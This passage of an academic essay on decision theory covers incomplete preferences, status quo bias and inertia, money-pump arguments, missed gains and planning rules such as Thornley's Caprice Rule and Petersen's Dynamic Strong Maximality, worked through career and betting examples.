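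These axioms hold exactly when the agent's choices can be described by a list of utility functions in the following way. If there is a status quo, the agent considers only options that score at least as high as it on every function, and takes the one with the highest total. If there is no status quo, it takes the option with the highest total. This fills two gaps in Bewley's theory, which does not determine the choice among several improvements or the choice without a status quo. With A as the status quo, an agent that adds u₁ and u₂ takes D, which totals 6.5, over A+, which totals 6. With no status quo, it takes A+ over B, which totals 5.

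The same agent keeps B if B is the status quo, even though it would choose A+ if there were no status quo. That makes its inertia harder to defend than that of Bewley's agent, which has no ranking of the two careers to act on. The first agent could use its total score to choose between them, but it lets the status quo limit which options it considers.

Masatlioglu and Ok also characterize a more general model in which acceptable moves need not be transitive. Someone might be willing to move from Boston to New York, and from New York to London, but not from Boston to London. They would choose New York over London if they started in Boston, but London if they started in New York. A list of utility functions that can each veto a move cannot produce this pattern, because if London scores at least as high as New York on every function, and New York at least as high as Boston, then London also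 scores at least as high as Boston on every function.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, applies the approach to uncertain prospects. He assumes one complete preference ordering for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. From axioms relating these orderings, he derives a set of priors such that the agent leaves the status quo only for something better under all of them. Bewley assumed incompleteness and inertia, whereas Ortoleva derives an underlying incomplete ordering from status quo bias. In one version, the agent uses a single prior from inside the set when it has no status quo. If that prior gives the drug a 0.4 chance of passing, an agent that starts with neither the ticket nor a sure 0.45 chooses the 0.45. If it starts with the ticket, it gives it up only for more than 0.6.

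*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) studies a more cautious agent, which leaves the status quo only if the new option's lowest expected utility is higher than the status quo's highest. For exchanges between the ticket and cash, this rule gives the same answers as Bewley's. But if the agent holds the ticket and someone offers the same ticket plus a sure 0.1, the new option is worth at least 0.4 and the old one at most 0.6, so the agent refuses the free bonus. Echenique and colleagues intend the rule to describe someone who knows the range of results each option may bring but can't compare the options state by state.

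Gerasimou's (2015) *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* does not use a completion. The agent has one incomplete preference relation, which doesn't change with the status quo and need only be acyclic. It leaves the status quo only for an option that it prefers to the status quo and that nothing else on the menu beats. If strict preference is not transitive, the agent can stay at the status quo even when it prefers something else. Suppose it prefers x to the status quo and y to x, but has no preference between y and the status quo. It won't move to x because it prefers y to x, and it won't move to y because it doesn't prefer y to the status quo.

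Gerasimou adds an account of choice when none of the options is the status quo, as when someone without insurance considers several policies. The agent chooses an option if nothing on the menu beats it and it beats something else on the menu. If no option qualifies, the agent defers the choice. It defers when the menu contains only A+ and B. If A is added, it takes A+, because A+ now beats A and B still beats nothing. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent takes A+ in both cases.

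Deferral is hard to distinguish from keeping a status quo, because someone who accepts neither career stays unemployed. Gerasimou argues against listing "no choice" as one more option. The agent would seem to choose it over A+ when the menu contains only A+ and B, but to choose A+ over it once A is added. That looks inconsistent, although the agent simply couldn't compare A+ with B. But suppose the agent prefers both careers to unemployment, as Gerasimou assumes in such cases. If unemployment is an ordinary status quo, the agent should take one of the careers under the inertia rule. Gerasimou's agent stays unemployed if we instead treat unemployment as the absence of a choice.

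## Can the inert agent be money-pumped?

According to Bewley, the usual argument against incomplete preferences is that an agent that chooses haphazardly when it has no preference can choose intransitively, which lets a trader exploit it with a money pump. He replies that every version of his inertia rule prevents this. His reply gives good reason to think the agent won't be exploited, but it is less clear whether it also shows that the agent's preferences are not irrational.

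### Two swaps

In the four-option example, a trader can money-pump the agent with two offers. The agent starts in law, A, which scores (1, 3), and the trader offers it philosophy, B, which scores (4, 1). The agent has no preference between them and accepts. The trader then offers A-, law with a pay cut, which scores (0, 2). The agent has no preference between B and A- either, and accepts again. It is now back in law on a lower salary, and it could have kept the higher one by refusing both offers.

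The agent never swapped anything for an option it liked less, but it didn't have to accept either trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump non-forcing and describes it as a poor scheme for the trader, who may give the agent B in exchange for A and then find that the agent keeps B.

### The argument for completeness

Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that forces the agent's hand. His argument that rational preferences must be complete uses these premises:

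1. Gaps are symmetrical. If a pay cut in law leaves the agent with no preference between law and philosophy, so does some pay cut in philosophy.
2. It is irrational to pass up an option knowingly and then end up with a worsened version of it.
3. Only the options still within reach bear on a choice. When the agent has no preference between them, it may therefore take either.
4. If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
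5. Whether a choice is irrational does not depend on what the agent actually does later.
6. As long as it has made no irrational choice, the agent expects to choose rationally later and takes this into account now.
7. If some preferences force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The key premise is that the agent may take either option when it has no preference between them. Gustafsson says that neither choice is irrational and declines to call both permitted, but the argument works either way.

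Going from A to B to A- is irrational, by the premise about worsened versions, so at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. The second can't be, because A is no longer available by then and the agent has no preference between B and A-. One objection is that the agent should assume its first swap was rational and keep B to make that assumption true, but Gustafsson answers that the loss of A is now a sunk cost. The first swap must therefore be irrational, even if the agent then keeps B, because whether that swap is rational cannot depend on what the agent does next.

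This gives a precautionary rule that an agent should not pass up an option if it would then face a choice between a worsened version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worsened version. An agent that follows this rule refuses B at the start and avoids the two-swap pump.

Gustafsson then builds a money pump that exploits the rule. Suppose the agent starts with A+, which scores (2, 4), and knows that a trader will offer up to four trades for it. Accepting any offer ends the series. The fourth offer is B-, philosophy with a pay cut, which scores (3, 0). The table works backwards from that offer.

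| Offer | In exchange for A+ | If the agent refuses | What the argument implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B- | It keeps A+ | It may take either |
| Third | B | It may end up with A+ or B- | Precaution requires B |
| Second | A- | It will take B | It may take either |
| First | A | It may end up with A- or B | Precaution requires A |

In this version of the argument, the agent has to accept the first offer and loses its raise, although it could have kept A+ by refusing every offer.

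The inert agent refuses all four offers, since A and A- are worse than A+ and neither B nor B- is better. Foresight doesn't change this, because an agent that knows it will refuse B- also knows that refusing the earlier offers will leave it with A+.

Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break its ties. He replies that his derivation of the precaution rule assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. The agent's habit would block the argument only if departing from it were irrational. He grants that it would be irrational if rationality required an agent to keep to its plan unless it preferred to leave it, but he rejects that requirement. Bewley can't easily appeal to it either, since he doesn't think rationality requires inertia.

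But under the precaution rule, an agent that knows it will keep A+ should then accept a pay cut now, as protection against a later swap that it knows it won't make. This strange result is a reason to doubt one of the premises, and a natural candidate is the premise that every irrational sequence involves an irrational choice. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete orderings. In our example, one ordering could give u₁ a weight of 0.9, so that B beats A by 3.7 to 1.2. The other could give u₁ a weight of 0.1, so that A- beats B by 1.8 to 1.3. Each swap is an improvement on one ordering, but the two together are a loss on both. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the whole sequence cannot guide the agent away from it at any particular moment. A policy of inertia does provide such guidance, even if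 rationality doesn't require the policy.

The inert agent's safety from money pumps doesn't refute Gustafsson. He says he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as effective ways of taking people's money. He is criticizing the preferences themselves, and an agent with irrational preferences can also have a habit that keeps them from costing it money.

### Why the inert agent escapes

The proof that inertia protects the agent is short. Let h₀ be what the agent holds at the start, and let h₁, h₂, …, hₙ be what it holds after each swap it accepts. Any money it has paid counts as part of the holding. The agent is inert, so each holding is strictly preferred to the one before:

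hₙ ≻ hₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ h₁ ≻ h₀.

Suppose the agent ended with a holding hₙ that was worse than some earlier holding hⱼ, so that hⱼ ≻ hₙ. Then hⱼ ≻ hₙ ≻ hₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ hⱼ₊₁ ≻ hⱼ, which is a closed chain of strict preferences. If the agent's preferences are acyclic, no such chain exists, so no series of swaps can leave the agent with something worse than it held earlier. In the two-swap pump, the agent refuses the first swap because it does not strictly prefer B to A.

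The converse also holds. If the agent's strict preferences form a cycle, a trader can lead it around the cycle by offering it, at each step, something it strictly prefers to what it has. So an inert agent with fixed preferences is immune to money pumps made of finitely many swaps if and only if its strict preferences are acyclic.

The proof doesn't assume completeness, independence, continuity or even transitivity. Consider an agent that prefers A+ to A and A to A-, but has no view on any lottery. It violates independence, which requires it to prefer an even chance of A+ or B to an even chance of A or B. No set of utility functions represents its preferences over lotteries, yet no trader can pump it while it is inert. Nor can a trader pump an inert agent that prefers z to y and y to x but has no view on z versus x. A set of utility functions can't represent those preferences even without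 lotteries, because unanimous preference is transitive. This agent can swap x for y and then y for z, which leaves it with something it considers neither better nor worse than x.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that the classic money pump works only against agents with cyclical strict preferences, so it does not defend transitivity in general. Immunity to money pumps is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the transitive preferences described by Bewley or by Dubra and colleagues.

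A reply to *Why Not Subagents?* points out that trading only for strictly preferred options protects an agent from the two-swap pump, but warns that this policy can still lead to dominated strategies. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses the policy to respond to philosophers who argue from long series of small changes that "better than" is not transitive. Handfield suggests instead that some of the options are incommensurate, and that a reasonable agent keeps to the status quo to avoid ending up with a poor choice among them.

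Even when preferences never change, one limit of the proof is that it covers only finite series of offers. Gustafsson imagines a trader who offers one raise after another without end, but takes back all the money and a further payment from anyone who accepts every offer. Each swap is an improvement, and there is no last swap at which the agent could notice the loss. An ordinary expected utility maximizer that took the offers one at a time would lose money in the same way, so incomplete preferences are not the cause.

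The other limit is that the status quo must be something the agent really holds. Suppose an employer reorganizes the firm and makes everyone choose between two forms, one with default A- and alternative B, the other with default B- and alternative A. An agent that treats each default as its status quo ends up with A- or B-, because it doesn't prefer either alternative to the default on the same form. It takes a pay cut in one career or the other, although both careers were available without the cut. Foreseeing this doesn't help it choose a form, because it has no preference between A- and B-. Under Bewley's surprise version, an agent that had planned to stay in A could choose the second form and ask for A.

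### Tossing a coin at each gap

Danan showed in *Randomization vs. selection* (2010) that systematically randomizing between incomparable options, for example by tossing a coin, can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. An agent can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. If the agent is indifferent between the options, randomizing is no worse than selecting.

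In the two-swap pump, an agent that tosses a fair coin at each gap accepts B with probability ½. If it does, it then accepts A- with probability ½. If it keeps A instead, it turns down A- without a toss, because it prefers A. It therefore ends with A- a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and A half the time.

A trader who repeats the offers can do much better. Suppose the trader offers B up to k times, until the agent accepts, and then offers A- up to k times. The agent refuses k offers in a row with probability 1/2ᵏ, so it ends with A- with probability (1 − 1/2ᵏ)², which is about 0.77 when k is 3 and about 0.94 when k is 5. So against an agent that tosses coins, the pump works better than Gustafsson's remark about non-forcing pumps suggests.

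An agent with transitive preferences that is indifferent between A and B can toss a coin to decide whether to swap one for the other, as often as it likes. If it ends up with B, it will refuse to trade B for A-, because it prefers A to A- and likes B exactly as much as A.

Deliberate selection prevents the loss only if the selections are consistent. An agent that selects B over A must also select B over A-, a worse version of A. An agent with a taste for novelty would instead trade A for B and then B for A-, and end up worse off than it started. Inertia and a fixed utility function both prevent this.

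### Offers the agent foresees

According to Bewley, the agent's successive choices cannot be intransitive when offers come as surprises, but some may be intransitive if the agent foresees a series of offers or thinks one possible. He adds that there is still no money pump, because an undominated plan guides the choices.

To see how both can be true, suppose an agent in A knows that a trader will offer it B for A, then A- for B, and then A+ for A-, making each later offer only if the agent has accepted the one before. The possible results are A, B, A- and A+. A plan that ends with A+ is undominated, and so is one that ends with B. An agent that follows the first plan takes B over A and then A- over B, although it prefers A to A-. Taken one by one, these choices are intransitive. But the agent takes A- only on the way to A+, which is better than where it started. If there were no third offer,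 a plan with the same first two swaps would end at A-, and the plan to refuse everything would dominate it. (An agent that is inert one offer at a time never sets out, and so misses the raise.)

This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's forecast. If the trader withdraws the third offer once the agent has reached A-, the agent is left with a pay cut. That is not a money pump by Gustafsson's standard, because the trader knew something the agent didn't.

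The agent must also carry out its plan. The plan to take B and stop there is undominated, but once the agent has B, it does not prefer keeping B to going on to A-. The inert agent stays at B because keeping B is now its plan. Gustafsson, however, denies that having made the plan is any reason to follow it.

### Learning between offers

The immunity proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, but evidence can change them. An agent might buy a ticket on the new drug for 0.25, hear bad news about the trial, and sell the ticket for 0.1. It has lost 0.15, but good news would have made the ticket more valuable, and an agent with a single prior could lose money in the same way. A loss would threaten immunity only if the agent suffered it whatever it learned.

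The most worrying evidence widens the range of probabilities whatever it turns out to be. Suppose the agent's probability that the drug passes, π, ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone has also tossed a fair coin, independent of the trial, and a ticket pays 1 if it landed heads. That ticket is worth exactly 0.5 under every prior. The agent will now learn only whether the two results match, meaning heads and a pass or tails and a fail.

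The probability of a match is ½π + ½(1 − π), which is ½ whatever π is. Given a match, the probability of heads is ½π divided by ½, which is π. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − π.

| What the agent knows | Lowest probability of heads | Highest probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The results match | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The results do not match | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose the agent has 0.45 in cash and no other stake. Before it learns anything, a trader offers it the heads ticket for 0.45, and it accepts. After it learns whether the results match, the trader offers to buy the ticket back for 0.44. An agent that takes either option at a gap may sell after either message, for a certain loss of 0.01. The inert agent keeps the ticket, because it would sell only for more than 0.6 after a match or more than 0.7 after a mismatch, and either sale would make a profit.

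An agent with the same priors loses the 0.01 if it follows the worst-case rule and considers each offer as it comes. It pays 0.45 for a ticket it values at 0.5. Afterwards it values the ticket at 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the message, and sells it for 0.44 either way. So inertia protects against a loss here that complete preferences at each moment don't prevent.

The inert agent would be safe in this example with other numbers too, because Bewley's agent updates each of its priors separately by conditional probability. Under any one prior, a swap that the agent accepts before the evidence arrives raises the expected value of its holdings. A swap that it accepts after a particular message raises their expected value given that message, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected value at the start is the average of the expected values after each possible message, weighted by the probability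 of each message under that prior. The agent's whole course of trading therefore has a higher expected value under that prior than refusing every swap. Since this is true of every prior in the set, the agent at the start strictly prefers that course to keeping its original holding. A course of trading that lost money after every message would be worse than refusing every swap under every prior, so the agent cannot be following one.

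This argument treats the offers as part of the evidence. If a trader who knows how the trial went sells tickets only when the drug has failed, the agent must take the offer as a sign of failure, or it will steadily lose money. The argument does not cover gains the agent forgoes, such as a sale at 0.55 that it would have accepted before the message but refuses after either message.

Evidence can also change the set of priors in ways that conditional probability doesn't describe. A scandal over the trial's data, for example, might lead the agent to take seriously some priors it had ruled out. If the agent only ever adds priors, it still can't be money-pumped. Its later sets all contain the original priors, so every swap it accepts would also have been acceptable under the original set, and the earlier proof applies to that set. If it only ever discards priors, every swap it accepted is still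 an improvement under its final set, so the proof applies to that set.

An agent whose range of probabilities both narrows and widens over time can lose money. Suppose its range for the drug narrows from 0.3–0.6 to 0.5–0.6, and it buys a ticket for 0.45. The range then widens to 0.3–0.6 again and narrows to 0.3–0.4, and the agent sells the ticket for 0.42. Each swap was a strict improvement under every prior the agent held at the time, but together they lost it 0.03. If the agent could have foreseen these revisions, this is a money pump, and inertia does not prevent it. An agent with a single prior would lose in the same way if its probability moved predictably from 0.5 to 0.4.

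## What gains does the inert agent miss?

The immunity proof shows that the inert agent never ends up with something worse than it held earlier, but not that it gets everything it could have had. Suppose a law firm gives raises only to people it hires from outside. An agent works there in law, A, which scores (1, 3). It can move to philosophy, B, which scores (4, 1), and after a few weeks the firm will offer to hire it back with a raise, A+, which scores (2, 4). The agent refuses B because u₂ would fall from 3 to 1, so it stays in A and misses the raise it could have had after two swaps.

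The agent has followed a dominated plan, because it prefers A+ to A and could have got A+ by accepting both offers. But this is not a money pump, because the agent has paid nothing and kept what it had. A trader can repeat a money pump until the agent has nothing left. This agent misses at most one raise by refusing, though it may miss another next year.

Telling the agent about both offers would not help, because once in B it would also refuse A+, which would lower u₁ from 4 to 2. An inert agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour therefore expects to stay in B if it goes there, and it has no preference between B and A. Only the agent's own policy keeps A+ out of reach, so the unavailability of A+ is a poor defence of that policy. An agent that could bind itself to both swaps would get the raise, as would a committee whose members could make a binding deal.

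### Did the agent know what was coming?

If the agent has never heard of the firm's hiring practice, its refusal is hard to criticize. An expected utility maximizer could miss the raise in the same way. With weights of 0.3 on u₁ and 0.7 on u₂, it values A at 2.4 and B at 1.9, so it turns B down if it doesn't know that B leads to A+. Unlike the inert agent, it accepts B once it knows this, because it values A+ at 3.4.

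*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* states a principle that fits this judgment. When no risk is involved, it is less rational to carry out a sequence of choices if one knows in advance that another available sequence has a better outcome. An agent that doesn't know about the second offer doesn't violate this principle.

The paper also rejects the principle for agents that do know. It compares two cases that both end in a choice between A and B. In the first, the agent has passed up A+ in favour of B, so the principle requires it to keep B. In the second, it has passed up B+, an improved job in philosophy, in favour of A, so the principle requires it to keep A. Yet the available options and how they compare are the same in both cases. The paper concludes that what the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost, and that an agent can money-pump itself without being any less rational for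 it.

This excuse does not easily extend to the missed raise. In the paper's two cases, the better option is already gone when the agent makes the choice that the principle criticizes. Here the agent can still get A+ until it refuses B, so in this respect the missed raise is harder to excuse than a completed pump.

An agent often knows only that a second offer is possible. Suppose the firm will ask the agent back with probability q. The plan to accept B and return if asked scores 4 − 2q on u₁ and 1 + 3q on u₂. It always beats A's score of 1 on u₁, but it beats A's score of 3 on u₂ only when q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9 the plan scores (2.2, 3.7), so refusing B is a mistake by the agent's own preferences. At q = 0.5 it scores (3, 2.5), and the agent can reasonably stay where it is, because it might get stuck in philosophy.

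### When inertia misses nothing

The agent misses the raise because the firm offers A+ only to those who have left. Suppose instead that offers arrive in a fixed order and the agent can exchange whatever it holds for each one as it comes. Then an inert agent with transitive preferences never ends up with something worse than an option it was offered.

To see why, suppose it ended with h after being offered some x that it preferred to h. Let g be what it held when x arrived. Every swap the agent makes is an improvement, so h is either g or better than g. Since x ≻ h, transitivity gives x ≻ g, so the agent would have accepted x. From then on it would have held x or something better, so it could not have ended with h.

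An agent can go through a list of options, starting with the first and keeping its current choice whenever the next option is incomparable with it. With A, A+ and B as the options, the agent ends with B if B comes first and with A+ otherwise. No order leaves it with A. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies this procedure and characterizes all the patterns of choice that can result.

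The argument needs transitivity, although immunity to money pumps did not. For example, the earlier agent prefers z to y and y to x but has no preference between z and x. If it starts with x and is offered z and then y, it refuses z and accepts y. It ends with y even though it was offered z, which it prefers to y.

According to Handfield, Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) proved that an agent who keeps the status quo is guaranteed to avoid suboptimal outcomes in "a broad class of choice problems". The class cannot include every problem, because the law firm is a counterexample. Handfield himself tests the policy by having an agent choose between pairs of options, and he stipulates that the agent must not believe later offers depend on its present choices, which excludes the law firm.

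The four careers illustrate the rational intransitivity in Mandler's title. An agent in A turns down B, an agent in B turns down A+, and an agent in A accepts A+. Someone who inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that the agent prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, which is a cycle. But the cycle does the agent no harm, because the refusals leave it where it is and its only move is from A to A+.

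Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that preferences can be incomplete if they are judgments about one's own welfare, and that if they are defined by choices, those choices can be intransitive. Either way, he concludes, agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless something unambiguously better comes along. The missed raise counts as harm if the agent's position is compared with what it could have had, but not if it is compared with where the agent started.

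Mandler (2004) argued in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest for an agent with incomplete preferences, so there is no reason the habit should not persist. This is persuasive where offers don't depend on what the agent holds. But a lawyer who sees colleagues leave and return on higher salaries has a self-interested reason to change the habit.

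The agent could have got the raise without changing her preferences, though. *Choices without preferences* divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preferences and a theory of how to implement them, and argues that conservative policies can implement incomplete preferences effectively. On this division, missing the raise is a failure of implementation, because the agent already prefers A+ to A and a different policy could have got her to A+.

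### An offer too unlikely to plan for

Bewley constructed an example to show that an agent sometimes can't safely ignore a possibility, however improbable, though the uncertain offer from the law firm might suggest otherwise.

A person spends money in periods 0 and 2, and spending x in a period gives utility log(1 + x). Income arrives only in period 2 and is 3 in a low state and 5 in a high state. The person can borrow without interest in period 0 and repay in period 2. The probability of the low state, π, lies between 1/6 and 1/3. The person thinks there is a small probability α that someone will offer insurance in period 1. The insurance adds two units of income in the low state for each unit given up in the high state.

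If we ignore the insurance, borrowing b gives an expected utility of

log(1 + b) + π log(4 − b) + (1 − π) log(6 − b).

For π = 1/3, the best amount to borrow is 2. At that point, spending a little more in period 0 raises utility by 1/3 per unit, and repaying it lowers expected utility by ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ¼, which is also 1/3. The person is left with 1 to spend in the low state and 3 in the high state. Without insurance, this plan is best under one of the person's priors, so no other plan is better under all of them.

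Now suppose the person is offered the insurance. Buying a units of cover for the low state costs a/2 in the high state. For a small purchase, expected utility changes by πa/2 − (1 − π)a/8, which is a gain of a/12 at π = 1/3 and a loss of a/48 at π = 1/6. Each further unit of spending adds less utility than the last, so a larger purchase does no better per unit, and at the lowest prior any purchase loses at least a/48. The insurance is worth buying only if π is above 1/5, so the person has no preference between buying and declining, and under inertia they decline.

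But the person could have borrowed slightly more in period 0, say 2 + ε, and planned to buy ε units of cover if the offer came. The table gives the gain per unit of ε from each part of this plan for very small ε.

| Change to the original plan | Gain at π = 1/6 | Gain at π = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow more, without insurance | 1/24 | 0 |
| Buy insurance, without borrowing more | −1/48 | 1/12 |
| Do both | 1/48 | 1/12 |

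At π = 1/3, extra borrowing leaves expected utility unchanged at the margin and the insurance is a gain. At π = 1/6, the extra borrowing gains twice as much as the insurance loses. The first row applies if no offer comes, and the last row applies if one does. The expected gain per unit is therefore α/12 at π = 1/3, and α/48 + (1 − α)/24 at π = 1/6. Both are positive for every α above zero. Expected utility is linear in π, so the gain is also positive under every prior in between, and the original plan is dominated however small the chance of an offer.

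Bewley adds that if the person had chosen how much to borrow using a prior below 1/3, it would have been rational to plan to refuse the insurance, provided the offer was unlikely enough. This seems to hold only for priors below about 0.19, under which the insurance isn't worth its price. Under a prior of 1/4, for example, the best amount to borrow without insurance is about 2.09, but the insurance is worth buying if it is offered. Under any other prior, 2.09 is the wrong amount to borrow for someone who will never insure. No prior therefore makes it best to borrow 2.09 and refuse the insurance, so some other plan is better under every prior, however small α is.

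He considers limiting the choice to plans that are best under some intermediate prior, but rejects this because it would conflict with inertia. Sometimes the only undominated plan that improves on the status quo is best under a prior near the edge of the set.

The loss in the insurance example is small when the offer is unlikely. Suppose α is 0.01, and the person borrows 2.025 and plans to give up ⅔ of a unit in the high state for 1⅓ units in the low state. Compared with borrowing 2 and never insuring, this raises expected utility by about 0.0003 at π = 1/6 and 0.0004 at π = 1/3. The person would gain about as much from spending an extra thousandth of a unit in period 0, on top of the 2 they already spend. It would be reasonable to ignore such an offer if thinking about it took any effort.

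### What determines the size of the loss?

The width of the inert agent's probability range limits the certain gain it can miss on a pair of offers. In the drug trial example, its probability of a pass runs from 0.3 to 0.6, so it refuses the "pass" ticket at any price from 0.3 upwards and the "fail" ticket at any price from 0.4 upwards. If it refuses both, they must cost at least 0.7 together. The pair always pays 1, so the agent forgoes a certain gain of at most 0.3, the width of its range. If the tickets cost 0.45 each, it forgoes 0.1. An agent whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.5 could forgo at most 0.1 in this way, and an agent with a single prior would forgo nothing.

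The loss also depends on how often a second offer completes the first. Suppose the agent is offered a "pass" ticket at 0.45 on each of 100 trials, and a "fail" ticket at 0.45 follows in a proportion q of them, regardless of how the trials turn out. The inert agent buys nothing, so it gains nothing. The table compares two other agents. One knows which pairs will be completed and buys only those. The other buys every "pass" ticket and adds the "fail" ticket whenever it can.

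| Proportion of pairs completed | Gain from buying only complete pairs | Expected gain from buying every "pass" ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −12.5 to 14.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.5 to 10.5 |

When few pairs are completed, the inert agent gains only slightly less than one with perfect knowledge, and buying every first ticket could do much worse. When the proportion completed is above 0.6, buying every first ticket has a positive expected gain under every prior, so an agent that knows the proportion and still buys nothing follows a dominated plan. A wider range of doubt raises this threshold, because an agent left with an unmatched ticket stands to lose more. Wider doubt also makes the agent refuse more offers, but each refusal is easier to defend when the next offer is uncertain.

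The longer the useful sequence of trades, the further ahead the agent must look. Suppose a trial can end in failure, partial success or full success, and each result has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. A trader will sell three tickets in turn, one for each result, each paying 1 and costing 0.3. One ticket is worth between 1/6 and 1/2, so the agent has no preference about buying it. Any two cost 0.6 and are worth between 1/2 and 5/6, so it has no preference about buying them either. All three cost 0.9 and always pay 1. An agent that considers only the present offer and the next one never sees a combination it prefers to buying nothing, so it misses the sure gain of 0.1. With ten possible results and similar prices, an agent that looks eight offers ahead could still miss the gain.

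## Can planning ahead recover those gains?

The inert agent misses the law firm's raise even when it foresees both offers, because it judges each swap separately and knows that it will keep doing so. A planner is an agent that compares whole plans instead. It works out the result of each available plan, which may be a lottery, and ranks those results by its preferences. It then discards the dominated plans, picks any remaining plan and carries it out.

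At the law firm, the agent ends with A if it refuses to move, B if it moves and stays, and A+ if it moves and returns. The planner rules out refusing because it prefers A+ to A. It may pick either of the other plans, both of which begin with the move to philosophy. In the two-swap pump, it rules out the plan that ends in A-.

| How the agent chooses | Offered B for A, then A- for B | Offered B for A, then A+ for B |
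|---|---|---|
| Inertia | A | A |
| A coin toss at each gap | A, B or A- | A, B or A+ |
| Planning | A or B | B or A+ |

The planner may still miss the raise by settling in philosophy, but it never ends up with A- when it could have kept A, or with A when it could have had A+.

### Remembering what it turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested a simpler policy: the agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A-, which is worse than A.

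Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and Y is worse than X. The policy then requires Z. Choosing Z would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X to choose between two worse options.

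If the agent can always keep what it holds, it doesn't need foresight. Suppose its current holding isn't worse than anything it has turned down, and someone unexpectedly offers it something better. The offer can't be worse than anything it turned down either, because by transitivity its current holding would then be worse too. So the agent can accept every improvement and still follow the policy. If it has no preference between the offer and its holding, it can compare the offer with the options it remembers turning down, and refuse if the offer is worse than one of them.

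But the policy does not secure the raise. An agent that refuses B and stays in A has turned down nothing better than A, because the firm has not yet offered A+. Thornley's Caprice Rule, from his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, covers this case. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Thornley named the rule after a similar one that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability distributions.

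At the law firm, the Caprice Rule requires the agent to accept B and then lets it return or stay. The rule also defeats Gustafsson's four-offer pump against cautious agents. It permits only A+ and B, so the agent never takes a pay cut to protect itself from its own later choices.

### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes this kind of planning and proves that it works. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit either. This definition covers both the pump and the missed raise.

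The theorem requires only Suzumura consistency, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. The coffee drinker from the opening section violates this condition, but an agent can meet it while preferring z to y and y to x and having no view on how z compares with x.

*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes strong maximality, a choice rule for such agents. The agent first discards every option that it disprefers to another. It then discards any option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this second step until there is nothing more to discard. Bradley showed that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. When preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing, because an option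 exactly as good as a dispreferred one is itself dispreferred.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other such plan was acceptable at an earlier point when this one was not.

In the two-swap pump, an agent that has reached B has no preference between keeping it and swapping it for A-. But at the start, ending with B was acceptable and ending with A- was not, so the second condition requires the agent to keep B.

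By the theorem, if the agent knows what choices it will face, a plan's continuation is permissible later exactly when the whole plan was permissible at the start. The proof relies on plans dropping out as the agent moves along, with none added, so a plan that nothing beat at the start is still unbeaten among those left. The converse can fail, since nothing beats A- once A is gone, so the second condition is necessary. The agent got where it is by following an acceptable plan, which is still available, and any plan that was unacceptable at the start now loses to it.

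If chance events intervene, the theorem makes three further assumptions:

1. A plan specifies what to do after each possible event, and its score on each utility function is the probability-weighted average of the scores of what follows.
2. The agent's ranking of two plans doesn't change as it moves along.
3. The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Suppose a plan includes a continuation after some possible event, but the agent would prefer another one available at that point. Switching to that one would improve the plan's average without changing the event's probability, so the original plan was dominated from the start. Petersen also shows that an agent does not need the assumption about probabilities if it applies the rule while reasoning backwards from its last choice. Backward reasoning with strong maximality alone can still miss a gain, because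 it compares options only locally.

The theorem covers decision problems of any finite size, but it assumes the agent has a single probability for each event. It therefore applies when the agent's tastes don't rank two options, such as law and philosophy, but not directly to Bewley's agent, which has many priors. That agent can still discard any plan that does worse than another plan under every prior, such as refusing both tickets on the drug trial.

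### Can a plan bind the agent?

A planner that keeps B because of an earlier plan is making what philosophers call a resolute choice, an idea Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent may have to act against its own preferences. The stamp collector in the opening section could plan to stop before she has paid to go round the whole cycle. But wherever she stops, she will have to refuse a trade that she prefers at that moment.

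Thornley replies that this is a problem for cyclic preferences but not for incomplete ones. Someone holding B does not prefer A- to B, so following an earlier plan to keep B overrides no preference and only breaks a tie. Petersen's rule works the same way, since its second condition only narrows a choice among options that are all strongly maximal.

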